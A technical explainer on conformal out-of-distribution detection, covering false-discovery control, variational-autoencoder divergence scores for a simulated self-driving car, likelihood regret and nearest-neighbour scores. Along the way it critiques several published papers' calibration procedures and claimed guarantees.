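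Calibration-conditional p-values need even more data. With the Simes limits and δ at 10%, the smallest possible p-value is about 4.6/n, so flagging one input in 1,000 would take about 46,000 calibration examples. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software, nonconform, can also produce arbitrarily small p-values by fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores and reading p-values from its tail. But they warn that this method isn't conformal and doesn't guarantee FDR control in finite samples.

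### Experiments with many calibration sets

To see how much luck matters, Bates and colleagues simulated 100 practitioners. Each had 1,000 examples for training, 1,000 for calibration, and 100 test sets of 1,000 points, 10% of which were outliers. The practitioners used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target of 10%. Ordinary p-values kept the FDR within the target on average, but too many practitioners exceeded it. With calibration-conditional p-values, at least 90% of practitioners stayed within the target, but they detected fewer outliers.

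They repeated the comparison on seven real datasets with an isolation forest, which scores points by how few random splits separate them from the rest. They used Storey's correction and a target FDR of 20%. The table shows the five datasets on which the detector found a substantial share of the outliers. "Adjusted" refers to calibration-conditional p-values with δ = 10%, and the 90th percentile is the FDR that one practitioner in ten exceeded.

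| Dataset | Mean FDR, ordinary | 90th percentile of FDR, ordinary | 90th percentile of FDR, adjusted | Mean detection rate, ordinary | Mean detection rate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
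| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

The adjustment removed almost no detections on the Shuttle data, where the score separates outliers well, but it removed more than three-quarters of them on Digits. Digits also had the smallest of the five calibration sets, with about 1,100 examples. An engineer with a good score can therefore protect against an unlucky calibration set and lose few detections, but may lose most of them if the score is mediocre.

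Hennhöfer and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2026. In a single demonstration on the Shuttle data, with 1,000 calibration points and a target FDR of 20%, an isolation forest had an FDR of 18% and detected 99% of the anomalies. They then compared ordinary and calibration-conditional p-values over 20 random trials, using a bootstrap form of calibration. The calibration-conditional p-values reduced the 90th percentile of the FDR but lowered the detection rate. In another 50 trials, they varied the amount of normal data from 250 to 1,000 examples and found that detection depended strongly on the size of the calibration set.

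### Calibrating on all the normal data

With so few examples, setting half aside for calibration takes a lot of data away from training. Cross-conformal methods avoid this by calibrating on every example, each scored by a model that wasn't trained on it. The jackknife, the most thorough version, trains each model on all but one example. Bootstrap calibration instead trains each model on a sample drawn from the data with replacement. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the examples, and each example's score comes from the models that weren't trained on it.

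Neither approach keeps the exact guarantee. Each normal example is used to train the models that score the others, but the new input isn't, so the scores are no longer exchangeable. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, describe the results as approximations. They also leave open whether the p-values have the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg proof requires.

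They tested these methods on eight datasets with three detectors: an isolation forest, a simple nearest-neighbour detector and an ensemble detector based on nearest neighbours. For each dataset they drew 25 sets of normal data and paired each with 100 test sets. The target FDR was 10%. The gains were largest on small datasets. On WBC, a medical dataset with 223 examples, the split method had at most about 55 examples for calibration. The simple nearest-neighbour detector found 7.2% of the anomalies with a split and 63.8% with bootstrap calibration, while the FDR rose from 3.4% to 7.8%, still below the target. On Satellite, with 6,435 examples, detection rose only from 35.4% to 36.7%.

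Bootstrap calibration normally keeps all its models and uses them to score both the calibration examples and new inputs, which takes time and memory. A version that needs less of both scores new inputs with one final model trained on all the data, so the calibration examples and new inputs are scored by different models. With the ensemble detector on the Musk dataset, this version had a false discovery rate (FDR) of 18.9%, the one result clearly above the target. Keeping all the models lowered it to 7.6%, and both versions detected every anomaly.

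## How does a variational autoencoder's divergence serve as a nonconformity score?

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score, but the detection rate depends on how good the score is. A good score is hard to design for camera images because each image contains thousands of pixel values, few of which are informative on their own. A variational autoencoder (VAE) condenses each image into a probability distribution over a few dozen hidden variables. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this distribution is from a fixed reference distribution, and a detector can use it as the score.

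### Encoder, hidden variables and decoder

A VAE consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each hidden variable. These numbers define a normal distribution, q(z|x), over the values z of the hidden variables. The decoder is trained to rebuild the image from a random draw from that distribution. Since there are far fewer hidden variables than pixels, the networks can only do this well by learning the main ways the training images differ, such as brightness or the distance to the car in front.

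Training adjusts both networks to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over the training images:

average of ln p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term, the reconstruction term, is averaged over draws of z from q(z|x) and is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. The second term subtracts the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior p(z), which is fixed in advance. The prior is usually a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for each hidden variable. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, explain that the whole expression is a lower bound on ln p(x), the log likelihood the model assigns to the image. Computing the exact likelihood would require averaging over every possible z, which is impractical.

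The two terms conflict. The decoder does best when different images have clearly different means and small standard deviations. The KL term is smallest when every image has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which would give the decoder no information about the image. A β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β, and values above 1 give the term more weight.

### The divergence for one hidden variable

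The KL divergence is the average of ln q(z) − ln p(z) over draws from q. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, compared with a standard normal,

ln q(z) − ln p(z) = −½ ln σ² − (z − μ)²/(2σ²) + z²/2.

The average of (z − μ)² is σ², and the average of z² is μ² + σ². Substituting these gives

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the divergence is zero. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, it is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 2.32. The mean contributes 2 and the narrower spread contributes 0.32. For several independent hidden variables, the total is the sum of their divergences.

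*Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) gives an identity in which the average KL term over the data equals the mutual information between images and hidden variables (how much one reveals about the other) plus the divergence between the prior and the pooled encodings of all the images. The average score of normal images is therefore positive if the VAE has learned anything about them.

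Suppose one hidden variable records the rain level. Every normal image has σ = 0.1, and the means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.99. The pooled draws then have variance 0.99 + 0.01 = 1 and match the prior exactly, so the average divergence, 2.30, consists entirely of mutual information. The lowest score a normal image can get is 1.81, when μ = 0.

### Divergence, reconstruction error and the full objective

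The same network can provide two other scores. One is the reconstruction error, which Cai and Koutsoukos used for their braking car. *WQLCP* (2025), which adapts conformal prediction to changing data, also uses the reconstruction loss because it directly reflects how well the model reproduces an input. The other is the full training objective with its sign reversed, which approximates how unlikely the image is under the model.

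The KL score and the reconstruction error can disagree. The encoder might give an unusually bright image an extreme mean, and therefore a high KL score, yet the decoder might reconstruct the image well. An ordinary road photographed through a scratched lens might have a typical encoding but a large reconstruction error, because the decoder has never learned to reproduce scratches.

The full objective usually tracks the reconstruction term because that term is much larger. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and the VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained needs about 4.12 bits for each, or roughly 12,700 bits in all. Thirty hidden variables with a divergence of 2.30 nats each would contribute about 100 of those bits. A detector that uses the KL term alone therefore measures differences in divergence that barely change the full objective. It also needs only the encoder, which saves memory.

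### A divergence detector for a simulated car

Ramakrishna and colleagues built such a detector for a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network steers the car from camera images, and when the detector raises an alarm, the simulator's autopilot takes over. In one run without this protection, rain heavier than any in the training images made the network steer the car into a side wall.

The normal data came from eight simulated scenes of 750 images each. Rain and brightness varied between 0 and 50% on the simulator's scales. The researchers split the 6,000 images into a proper training set of 4,000 and a calibration set of 2,000.

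The network's designers wanted individual hidden variables to respond to individual features, so that one would track rain and another brightness. They measured this with the mutual information gap. For each feature, this is the information carried by the most informative hidden variable minus that carried by the second most informative, divided by the feature's entropy (its total information). They searched over β and the number of hidden variables, and chose β = 1.4 and 30 variables, which gave a gap of 0.0018. The gap can be as high as 1, so by this measure the network had hardly separated the features at all.

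They then selected the hidden variables to use in the score.

1. For each scene, they computed the KL divergence of every hidden variable on each image and averaged its absolute change from one image to the next.
2. They compared these averages across the three scenes that differed in rain, and kept the four variables whose averages varied most.
3. They did the same with the three scenes that differed in brightness.
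4. They merged the two lists, which left five variables because three appeared in both.

The nonconformity score is the average KL divergence of those five. The detector converts it into a p-value, combines the p-values of the last 20 images in a running total called a martingale, and raises an alarm when a further sum passes a threshold. The researchers set that threshold by trial and error, so their results measure how the whole system performs but don't test whether it keeps to a false-alarm rate fixed in advance.

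Each of the five test scenes lasted 20 seconds and contained 260 images. One stayed within the training conditions, and the detector raised no alarm. In the other four, conditions changed after two seconds: rain rose from 40% to 60%, brightness rose from 25% to 60%, both rose, or the car drove on an unfamiliar road. The detector raised an alarm in all four, on average 12.6 images after the change. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.98% on the normal scene, the scene with both changes and the scene with the unfamiliar road.

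Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the detection rate. The paper swaps their formulas. This doesn't affect the F1 score, which treats the two alike, but it makes the reported "minimum sensitivity" of 96% ambiguous. That term means the lower of the recall values for rain and brightness, but the printed recall formula would make it the lower precision.

The system was compared with two other kinds of detector. One, Deep-SVDD, trains a network to map normal images into a compact region and flags any image that falls outside it. The other uses a VAE's reconstruction error. For each kind, a rain detector and a brightness detector were also joined into a chain.

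| Detector | Time per image | Average delay | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, five variables | 74 ms | 12.6 images | 2.49 GB |
| Deep-SVDD | 41 ms | 11 images | 3.2 GB |
| Deep-SVDD, chain of two | 43 ms | 11.2 images | 6.4 GB |
| VAE reconstruction error | 53 ms | 13 images | 3.6 GB |
| VAE reconstruction error, chain of two | 57 ms | 12.9 images | 7.2 GB |

The divergence detector used the least memory but was the slowest, and it barely kept up with a camera that delivers an image every 77 ms. Its main advantage was in explaining alarms. The researchers separately monitored the hidden variable most sensitive to rain and the one most sensitive to brightness. On the unfamiliar road, the other detectors wrongly attributed their alarms to rain or brightness, with a precision of roughly 1%, while the divergence detector ruled out both causes with a precision of 46%.

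A much smaller trial used nuImages, a collection of real street photographs. The researchers trained on four scenes with both traffic and pedestrians, using β = 1.1 and four selected variables. The detector accepted all 30 images of a normal scene and flagged 65 of 70 images from a scene that had traffic or pedestrians but not both. The five misses were the first five images, before the running total had grown. Because the trial tested only one scene of each kind, and consecutive images resemble one another, it provides little evidence about either error rate.

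### Were the calibration images kept separate?

The published procedure suggests that the calibration images weren't kept separate from the training images. Ramakrishna and colleagues describe a split into 4,000 and 2,000 images, but their search algorithm trains every candidate network on all 6,000. They also used scenes from the full set to choose β, the number of hidden variables and the five variables in the score. If they followed the procedure as printed, the calibration images helped to build the score, so the false-alarm guarantee no longer applies.

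The direction of the error is hard to predict. A network has a better total objective on its training images, but the KL term alone could be lower or higher on them. If it is lower, normal images raise too many alarms, and if it is higher, the detector misses more OOD images. Scoring normal images from scenes not used in the design would show which error occurs.

Even in a correct split of these images, at least one scene must supply images to both the training and calibration sets, because 4,000 is not a multiple of 750. The car moves at half a metre per second and takes 13 images a second, so it travels about 4 cm between images. A calibration image from a shared scene may therefore have near-copies in the training set, while an image from a new drive does not. Keeping each scene in one set would avoid this, but with only eight scenes, few would remain for calibration.

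### When an unfamiliar image gets a low score

*Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) uses a similar score, the sum of the divergences over selected hidden variables, and states the assumption that the encoder will return high KL values for OOD images. Training does not ensure this, because it uses only normal images. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* notes that there is no theoretical guarantee that a VAE's encodings of an OOD dataset lie far from the prior.

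The formula shows how the assumption can fail. A precise encoding, with a small σ, scores higher than a vague one. If an image has none of the features the encoder learned, the encoder might return a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. The score would then be almost zero, below the 1.81 that every normal image reaches in the rain example, so the p-value would be 1 and the detector would treat the image as completely normal. More calibration data wouldn't help. In *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, a study of particle-collider data, Araz and Spannowsky (2025) note that conformal prediction doesn't improve a poorly trained model.

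A two-sided score is high for unusually low divergences as well as unusually high ones. The engineer finds the median divergence m on the proper training set and uses |KL − m| as the nonconformity score. In the rain example, m is about 2.03, so an image with zero divergence has a score of about 2.03. Only about 3.3% of normal images lie that far from the median, so a detector with ε at 5% and a large calibration set would flag the image. The conformal guarantee still holds, provided m isn't computed from the calibration set.

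*The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders* (2021) uses a prior that favours encodings at a certain distance from the origin. Its score is the reconstruction error plus half the squared difference between an encoding's distance from the origin and the favoured distance, so the score rises when an encoding is either too close to the origin or too far from it.

When there are many hidden variables, the sum of their divergences is roughly symmetric around its median. With a two-sided score, about half of the permitted false alarms therefore come from low sums, so the threshold for high sums has to rise and the score becomes less sensitive to them. A two-sided score also cannot detect an OOD image whose divergence falls in the normal range.

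### Unused and irrelevant hidden variables

During training, the KL term often pushes some hidden variables to the prior. Such a variable has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, so its divergence is always zero and provides no information about the image. If 25 of 30 variables were unused, averaging over all 30 instead of the other five would divide every score by six, and the ranks and p-values would stay the same.

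Hidden variables that differ among normal images for reasons unrelated to the change of interest make that change harder to detect. Suppose all the hidden variables have the same σ and, for normal images, their means follow independent standard normal distributions. An OOD image moves one of the means to 4 and leaves the others distributed as before. With ε at 5% and a large calibration set, a score based on five variables, including the shifted one, always detects the image. A score based on 30 detects it only about 53% of the time, because the variation in the other 29 often hides the change.

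Ramakrishna and colleagues report results with five selected variables and with all variables for three combinations of settings. These results mostly support selecting variables.

| Hidden variables and β | F1, five selected | F1, all | Minimum sensitivity, five selected | Minimum sensitivity, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, β = 1.0 | 95.8% | 85.9% | 63% | 73% |
| 40, β = 1.0 | 84.7% | 69.0% | 54% | 42% |
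| 30, β = 1.2 | 94.9% | 89.7% | 71% | 53% |

Selection raised the F1 score in all three cases but lowered the minimum sensitivity in one. The paper does not report the corresponding accuracy for the final network (β = 1.4) when the score uses all 30 variables. Selection also cut the time per image from roughly 400 ms to 75 ms. That saving probably comes from the software used, since the encoder computes every hidden variable in either case and the KL formula takes only a few arithmetic operations.

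Selecting variables that respond to known changes may discard one that would have responded to an unknown change. The choice also doesn't transfer reliably between datasets. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, trained an identical network on different data and found that a variable could drop out of the most informative group.

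### Likelihood regret

Scores based on the full objective can fail because a generative model can rate OOD images as more likely than normal ones, which researchers call the likelihood paradox. The VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 needed 4.12 bits per pixel value for new CIFAR-10 images, 3.63 for photographs of house numbers and 2.49 for images of a single colour, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The network also reconstructed the house numbers well, so reconstruction error did not easily distinguish them either.

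Part of the explanation is typicality. *Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a normal example usually has a likelihood below the maximum, so an OOD example closer to the peak can have a higher one. For example, the joint density of thirty standard normal variables is highest when all of them are zero, but the sum of their squares averages 30 and almost never falls below 10, so samples almost never land near that peak.

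The paradox can also occur in only one direction. Feng and colleagues describe pairs of datasets where a network trained on the first accepts images from the second, but a network of the same design trained on the second easily rejects images from the first. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the paradox as a limit on likelihood-based detection and lists several attempts to fix it.

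Likelihood regret, the remedy that Xiao and colleagues designed for VAEs, measures how much better the network could have done on one particular image.

1. Encode the image and estimate its log likelihood in the usual way.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder, or just the means and standard deviations it produced, to raise the objective for this image alone.
3. Estimate the log likelihood again and subtract the first value from the second.

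The regret is usually larger for an OOD image than for a normal one, because the trained encoder should already be close to the best choice for a normal image. The decoder has to stay fixed because otherwise the network could learn the new image. When the decoder was adjusted as well, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits with a network trained on clothing images fell from 0.988 to 0.124.

The table shows the AUROC of four scores when the VAE is trained on CIFAR-10. The complexity correction adjusts the likelihood for how well the image compresses as a PNG file. The likelihood ratio compares the VAE with a second model trained on randomly altered images.

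| OOD images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.792 | 0.998 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.875 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.691 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.714 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Single flat colour | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.974 |

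Likelihood regret is the only score here without a severe failure, although it separates scenes and faces from CIFAR-10 poorly. The researchers didn't test the KL divergence alone, but they tested a distance between encodings. Its AUROC was 0.279 for house numbers and 0.027 for handwritten digits, so using the hidden variables instead of pixels doesn't by itself prevent severe failures. Changing β doesn't prevent them either. For values from 0.1 to 10, the likelihood's AUROC on house numbers stayed between 0.15 and 0.20, and likelihood regret's stayed between 0.83 and 0.88.

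An engineer can calibrate likelihood regret like any other score, by running the same optimisation on every calibration image. At run time, however, the optimisation took just under 0.3 seconds per image in these experiments, which is too slow for a car that needs an answer 13 or 20 times a second.

### Conditional and motion-based designs

A VAE that encodes only the image can fail to detect a mismatch between the image and the system's prediction. Cai and colleagues therefore added a predictor, such as a digit classifier, and made the prior depend on its output. Encodings gather around a different centre for each predicted class, and the distance from an encoding to the centre of its predicted class can serve as the nonconformity score. They trained the network only on the proper training set, keeping the calibration images separate.

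The design was tested by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and treating the other four as OOD. The AUROC was 0.723 for the earlier VAE method, 0.870 for the distance to the class centre and 0.878 for the new network's reconstruction error. Another version weights each pixel's reconstruction error by that pixel's influence on the prediction. For the braking car, the training data excluded all obstacle distances between 15 and 45 metres. Plain reconstruction error missed 11 of 50 test runs that included those distances, and the weighted version missed two. But in separate tests on 50 normal runs, the weighted version raised false alarms in three, while the plain version raised none.

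Feng and colleagues replaced the image with its optical flow, the apparent movement of each point between video frames. Their VAE has one encoder for horizontal movement and another for vertical, and detects unusual motion from the hidden variables. They also replaced the standard normal prior with one estimated from the training data, which raised the F1 score by an average of 8% on simulated driving videos. The detector's average AUROC fell only from 0.986 to 0.980 when they tested it on a different driving dataset from the one it was trained on.

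### Claims to guarantee detection

All these designs try to improve the detection rate, and two related papers claim to guarantee it. In the earlier paper, *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran trained a VAE with 16 hidden variables on 1,600 simulated driving images. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes a bound that holds with a stated confidence. Their detector accepts an image if its encoding lies where the encodings of 200 calibration images are dense enough. These 200 came from the training images, so even the ordinary false-alarm guarantee is in doubt.

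They claim that, with confidence 1 − δ, the detector mistakes OOD inputs for normal ones with probability below ε (which here is not the significance level). To calculate ε, they draw N random encodings from the distribution the VAE has learned, count the number r that the detector rejects, and add a margin for sampling error. In one trial with δ at one in a million, the detector rejected 4,301 of 100,000 draws, and ε was 4.57%.

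This calculation uses no OOD inputs. The draws imitate normal data, so r/N estimates something close to a false-alarm rate. A detector that accepted every input would reject none of the draws, and the formula would reduce to 2 ln(1/δ)/N. The claimed bound on missed OOD inputs would then be about 0.03%, even though the detector would miss all of them.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The detector examines transitions, the steps from one state of the environment to the next. A transition can be OOD because the agent rarely met that state in training, or because the environment has changed, for example if gravity is stronger. Five conditional VAEs learn to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and the nonconformity score is the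 reconstruction error.

Calibration pools the errors of all five networks on normal transitions and sorts them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector flags a transition when all five errors are at or above the threshold. According to the paper, this "guarantees a true positive OOD detection rate of 1 − δ".

But 1 − δ is the share of *normal* errors above the threshold. With δ at 5%, a single network would flag about 95% of normal transitions. Five networks would flag between 75% and 95% of them, depending on how closely the networks' errors agree. The authors acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and say that using several networks reduces the false-alarm rate. The detection rate isn't guaranteed, because a changed environment can produce transitions that all five networks reconstruct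 well. For a single network, the claim would follow if OOD errors were generally at least as large as normal ones, but calibration on normal data can't check that assumption about the score.

The detector still ranked transitions well. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes, half of them unaltered, in each of four simulated environments, and reported overall AUROCs from 0.759 for balancing a pole on a cart to 0.875 for a four-legged robot. The four other detectors they tested had lower AUROCs. They didn't report detection and false-alarm rates at any chosen δ, so the experiments didn't test the claimed guarantee.

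## How do nearest neighbours serve as a nonconformity score?

A nearest-neighbour detector stores its training examples instead of condensing them into network weights, as a variational autoencoder does. It compares each new input with the few stored examples most similar to it. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, and anyone investigating an alarm can look at the neighbours to see how the input differs from them.

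### Two scores from the same neighbours

Let x₁, …, x_k be the k examples in the proper training set that lie closest to a new input x, and write ‖ ‖ for the length of a difference. One score is the average distance:

average distance = (‖x − x₁‖ + … + ‖x − x_k‖) / k.

*Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (Ishimtsev, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) uses the average distance to the k nearest neighbours as the score. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi, 2021) uses the sum of those distances. The sum is k times the average, so both scores give the same ranks and p-values.

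The other score is the error that remains when a combination of the neighbours stands in for the input:

reconstruction error = ‖x − (w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k)‖, where the weights w₁, …, w_k add up to 1.

If every weight is 1/k, the combination is the neighbours' mean. Other versions choose the weights separately for each input, either by giving closer neighbours more weight or by finding the weights that minimise the error.

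Authors use the phrase "k-nearest-neighbour reconstruction error" loosely, and some treat the two scores as almost the same thing. Ouyang, Echizen and Seo (2023), in *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance*, remark that the nearest-neighbour distance can be regarded as the distance from an input to the centre of its neighbours. The two are equal when k = 1, but usually not otherwise. For squared distances, the exact relation is

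average squared distance to the neighbours = (distance to their mean)² + average squared distance of the neighbours from their mean.

The last term measures how widely the neighbours are scattered. The average distance includes this scatter, but the reconstruction error from the mean does not.

### A worked example

Suppose k = 2 and the training set is (0,0), (1,0), (10,0) and (11,0), which form two clusters on a line. The table gives the scores of three new points. The second-to-last column uses the nonnegative weights that minimize the error, and the last column also allows negative weights.

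| New point | Average distance | Error from the mean | Error, no negative weights | Error, any weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5.5, 0) | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (21, 0) | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 0 |

The point (5.5,0) is midway between the two clusters. Its neighbours, (1,0) and (10,0), are both 4.5 away, but their mean is exactly (5.5,0), so its reconstruction error is zero. No score can be lower, so its p-value is 1. The point (0.5,1) is close to its neighbours, (0,0) and (1,0), but lies off the line that contains all the training points. Average distance gives the point in the gap a score about four times as high as this one, whereas reconstruction error gives a positive score only to the point off the line.

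Average distance therefore detects inputs in regions with few training examples, while reconstruction error detects departures from the local pattern of the data. Reconstruction error can miss an input in a gap between clusters, but if the reconstruction is the neighbours' mean, this happens only near the middle of the gap. Between 5 and 6 on the line, the two neighbours come from different clusters, and the error is at most 0.5. Just below 5, both neighbours come from the left-hand cluster, and the error jumps to about 4.5.

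The last row shows the effect of negative weights. The neighbours of (21,0) are (11,0) and (10,0), and weights of 11 and −10 rebuild it exactly, because 11 × 11 − 10 × 10 = 21. Allowing negative weights extends the points that two neighbours can rebuild from the segment between them to the whole line through them. Three neighbours that don't lie on one line can then rebuild every point in the plane. In general, once k exceeds the number of features, the error is usually zero for every input, so the detector never raises an alarm.

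A little extrapolation may be useful, since (12,0) could be an ordinary continuation of the right-hand cluster. An engineer can allow this by penalising large weights, so that rebuilding a distant point incurs a larger penalty.

Autoencoders extrapolate in a similar way. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) argues that some OOD images have encodings far from those of any training image but close to the surface of encodings and images that the network has learned, so the network reconstructs them well. The paper's remedy is to add the distance between the image's encoding and the average training encoding to the reconstruction error. This helps with inputs like (21,0), but not with a gap in the middle of the data. The average of the four training points above is (5.5,0), so the added term would also be zero at that point.

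### Weights that depend on distance

Ouyang and colleagues designed a score that joins neighbour distances with reconstruction error. It rebuilds the input from its k neighbours with weights that they call local conditional probabilities:

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / (the sum of the same expression over all k neighbours).

Closer neighbours get more weight, and a binary search sets the widths σᵢ. The score is the squared distance between the input and the weighted combination of its neighbours. It doesn't extrapolate, because all the weights are positive. It can still miss an input in the middle of a gap. For example, the two neighbours of (5.5,0) are equally far away and, with equal widths, get equal weights.

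The final formula in the paper omits the exponential required by the Gaussian kernel that the text describes. As printed, the weights would grow with distance. A stored example identical to the input would get a weight of zero, and the detector would rebuild the input entirely from the other examples. A correct implementation of the score needs the exponential.

The paper uses a plain threshold rather than conformal calibration. But the conformal procedure works with any fixed score, so it can calibrate this one without changes.

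### Which features to compare

Distances between raw images work poorly, partly because distances differ little relative to their size when there are many features. Suppose each of D features independently follows a standard normal distribution. The squared difference between two examples averages 2 per feature, so the distance between them is about √(2D), with a standard deviation of about 1 however large D is. With 3,072 features, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, almost all distances lie between 75 and 82.

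If an OOD input has one feature shifted by four standard deviations, its typical distance from a training example rises from about 3.2 to 5.1 when there are five features, but by only 0.1 when there are 3,072. Random variation easily hides such a small increase. The loss of contrast is smaller in real photographs because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but the unchanged features still dilute a change that affects only a few.

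Most detectors therefore compare features computed by a network. Ouyang and colleagues use the output of an autoencoder's encoder. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2020) uses the second-to-last layer of a classifier, which also saves memory and time.

A classifier may discard image details that don't help it tell its classes apart. If a digit classifier ignores colour, a red 3 has the same features as a white one, so distances between features can't reveal the difference. An autoencoder has to reproduce the whole image, so it may keep the colour, but it may also keep irrelevant details that add to every distance. Neither network may be trained on the calibration images.

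### The choice of distance

Ordinary Euclidean distance depends on units. A feature measured in millimetres counts a thousand times as much as the same feature measured in metres. Ishimtsev and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for this and for correlations between features:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training data. If the features are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each one by its standard deviation.

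The formula fails if some feature never varies. In the worked example, every training point has a second coordinate of zero, so Σ has no inverse. *Novelty detection on path space* (2025) scores a time series by its distance to the closest normal one, using a more general measure called the variance norm. Roughly, this distance is the largest difference between the two on any linear measurement whose variance over the normal data is at most 1. Every multiple of the second coordinate has zero variance, so the difference can be made arbitrarily large, and (0.5,1) would be infinitely far from the training points. An infinite distance may be right if the coordinate can't vary, but four examples are weak evidence that it can't.

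### The number of neighbours

With k = 1, a single OOD image left in the training set by mistake makes every similar image look normal. A larger k reduces this risk, but k shouldn't exceed the size of the smallest normal group. In the worked example, k = 4 makes every training point a neighbour of every input. The average distance is then 5.0 for (5.5,0), in the middle of the gap, and 5.25 for (0.5,0), inside a cluster, so the score wrongly treats the point inside the cluster as the more unusual of the two.

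Ishimtsev and colleagues say the two main drawbacks of nearest-neighbour distance are that it is very sensitive to k and has no natural scale. Conformal calibration provides a scale but doesn't help to choose k.

Niihori, Nishino and colleagues, in *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference*, point out that cross-validation can't choose k when there are no labelled anomalies to test against. One common heuristic tries several values for each input and keeps the highest score. To make different values comparable, they use

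score = ln(distance to the k-th neighbour) − (ln k)/D.

The correction follows from how distances scale in D dimensions. Where data are spread evenly, the number of examples within distance r is proportional to r^D, so the distance to the k-th neighbour is proportional to k^(1/D). The heuristic is compatible with conformal calibration if the detector applies the same rule to every calibration image. Choosing k because it gives low calibration scores would break the guarantee.

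A thesis on *the efficiency of conformal predictors for anomaly detection* proposes using the average p-value as another way to choose a score without labelled anomalies. The average has to include inputs unlike the normal data, because the average p-value on normal inputs alone is about 0.5 for every score.

### Normal data of uneven density

Laxhammar and Falkman describe a problem that no choice of k solves. If one group of normal examples is dense and another is sparse, an anomaly just outside the dense group can be closer to its neighbours than ordinary members of the sparse group are to theirs. Ship tracks, for example, run close together in a harbour and far apart at sea.

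Suppose the dense group has points 0.1 apart on a line, the sparse group has points 2 apart, and k = 2. An anomaly 0.8 beyond the end of the dense group has an average distance of 0.85 to its two nearest neighbours. An ordinary new point inside the sparse group has an average distance of 1, so it gets a higher nonconformity score than the anomaly.

Laxhammar and Falkman's remedy is the local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours.

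1. Measure the distance from each neighbour to its own k-th nearest neighbour.
2. Take the distance from the input to each neighbour, and replace it with the neighbour's own k-th distance if that is larger. This smooths out small variations.
3. Define the input's density as one divided by the average of these adjusted distances.
4. Compute the density of each neighbour in the same way, and divide their average density by the input's.

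The factor is about 1 inside either group, because the input and its neighbours have similar densities. It is about 5.7 for the point beyond the end of the dense group. The groups could instead be calibrated separately, but that requires knowing which group each input belongs to.

### Memory and search

A simple detector stores every training example and measures each new input's distance to all of them. For 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, it stores about 154 million numbers and reads them all for every input. Encoding each image as 64 numbers would reduce the total to 3.2 million. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* also describes a score based on the distance to the average example of each class, which requires storing only one point per class.

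Another solution is approximate search. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar examples into the same bins so that the detector searches only a few bins. This search may miss a true neighbour, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds if the detector uses the same search and the same bins for the calibration images.

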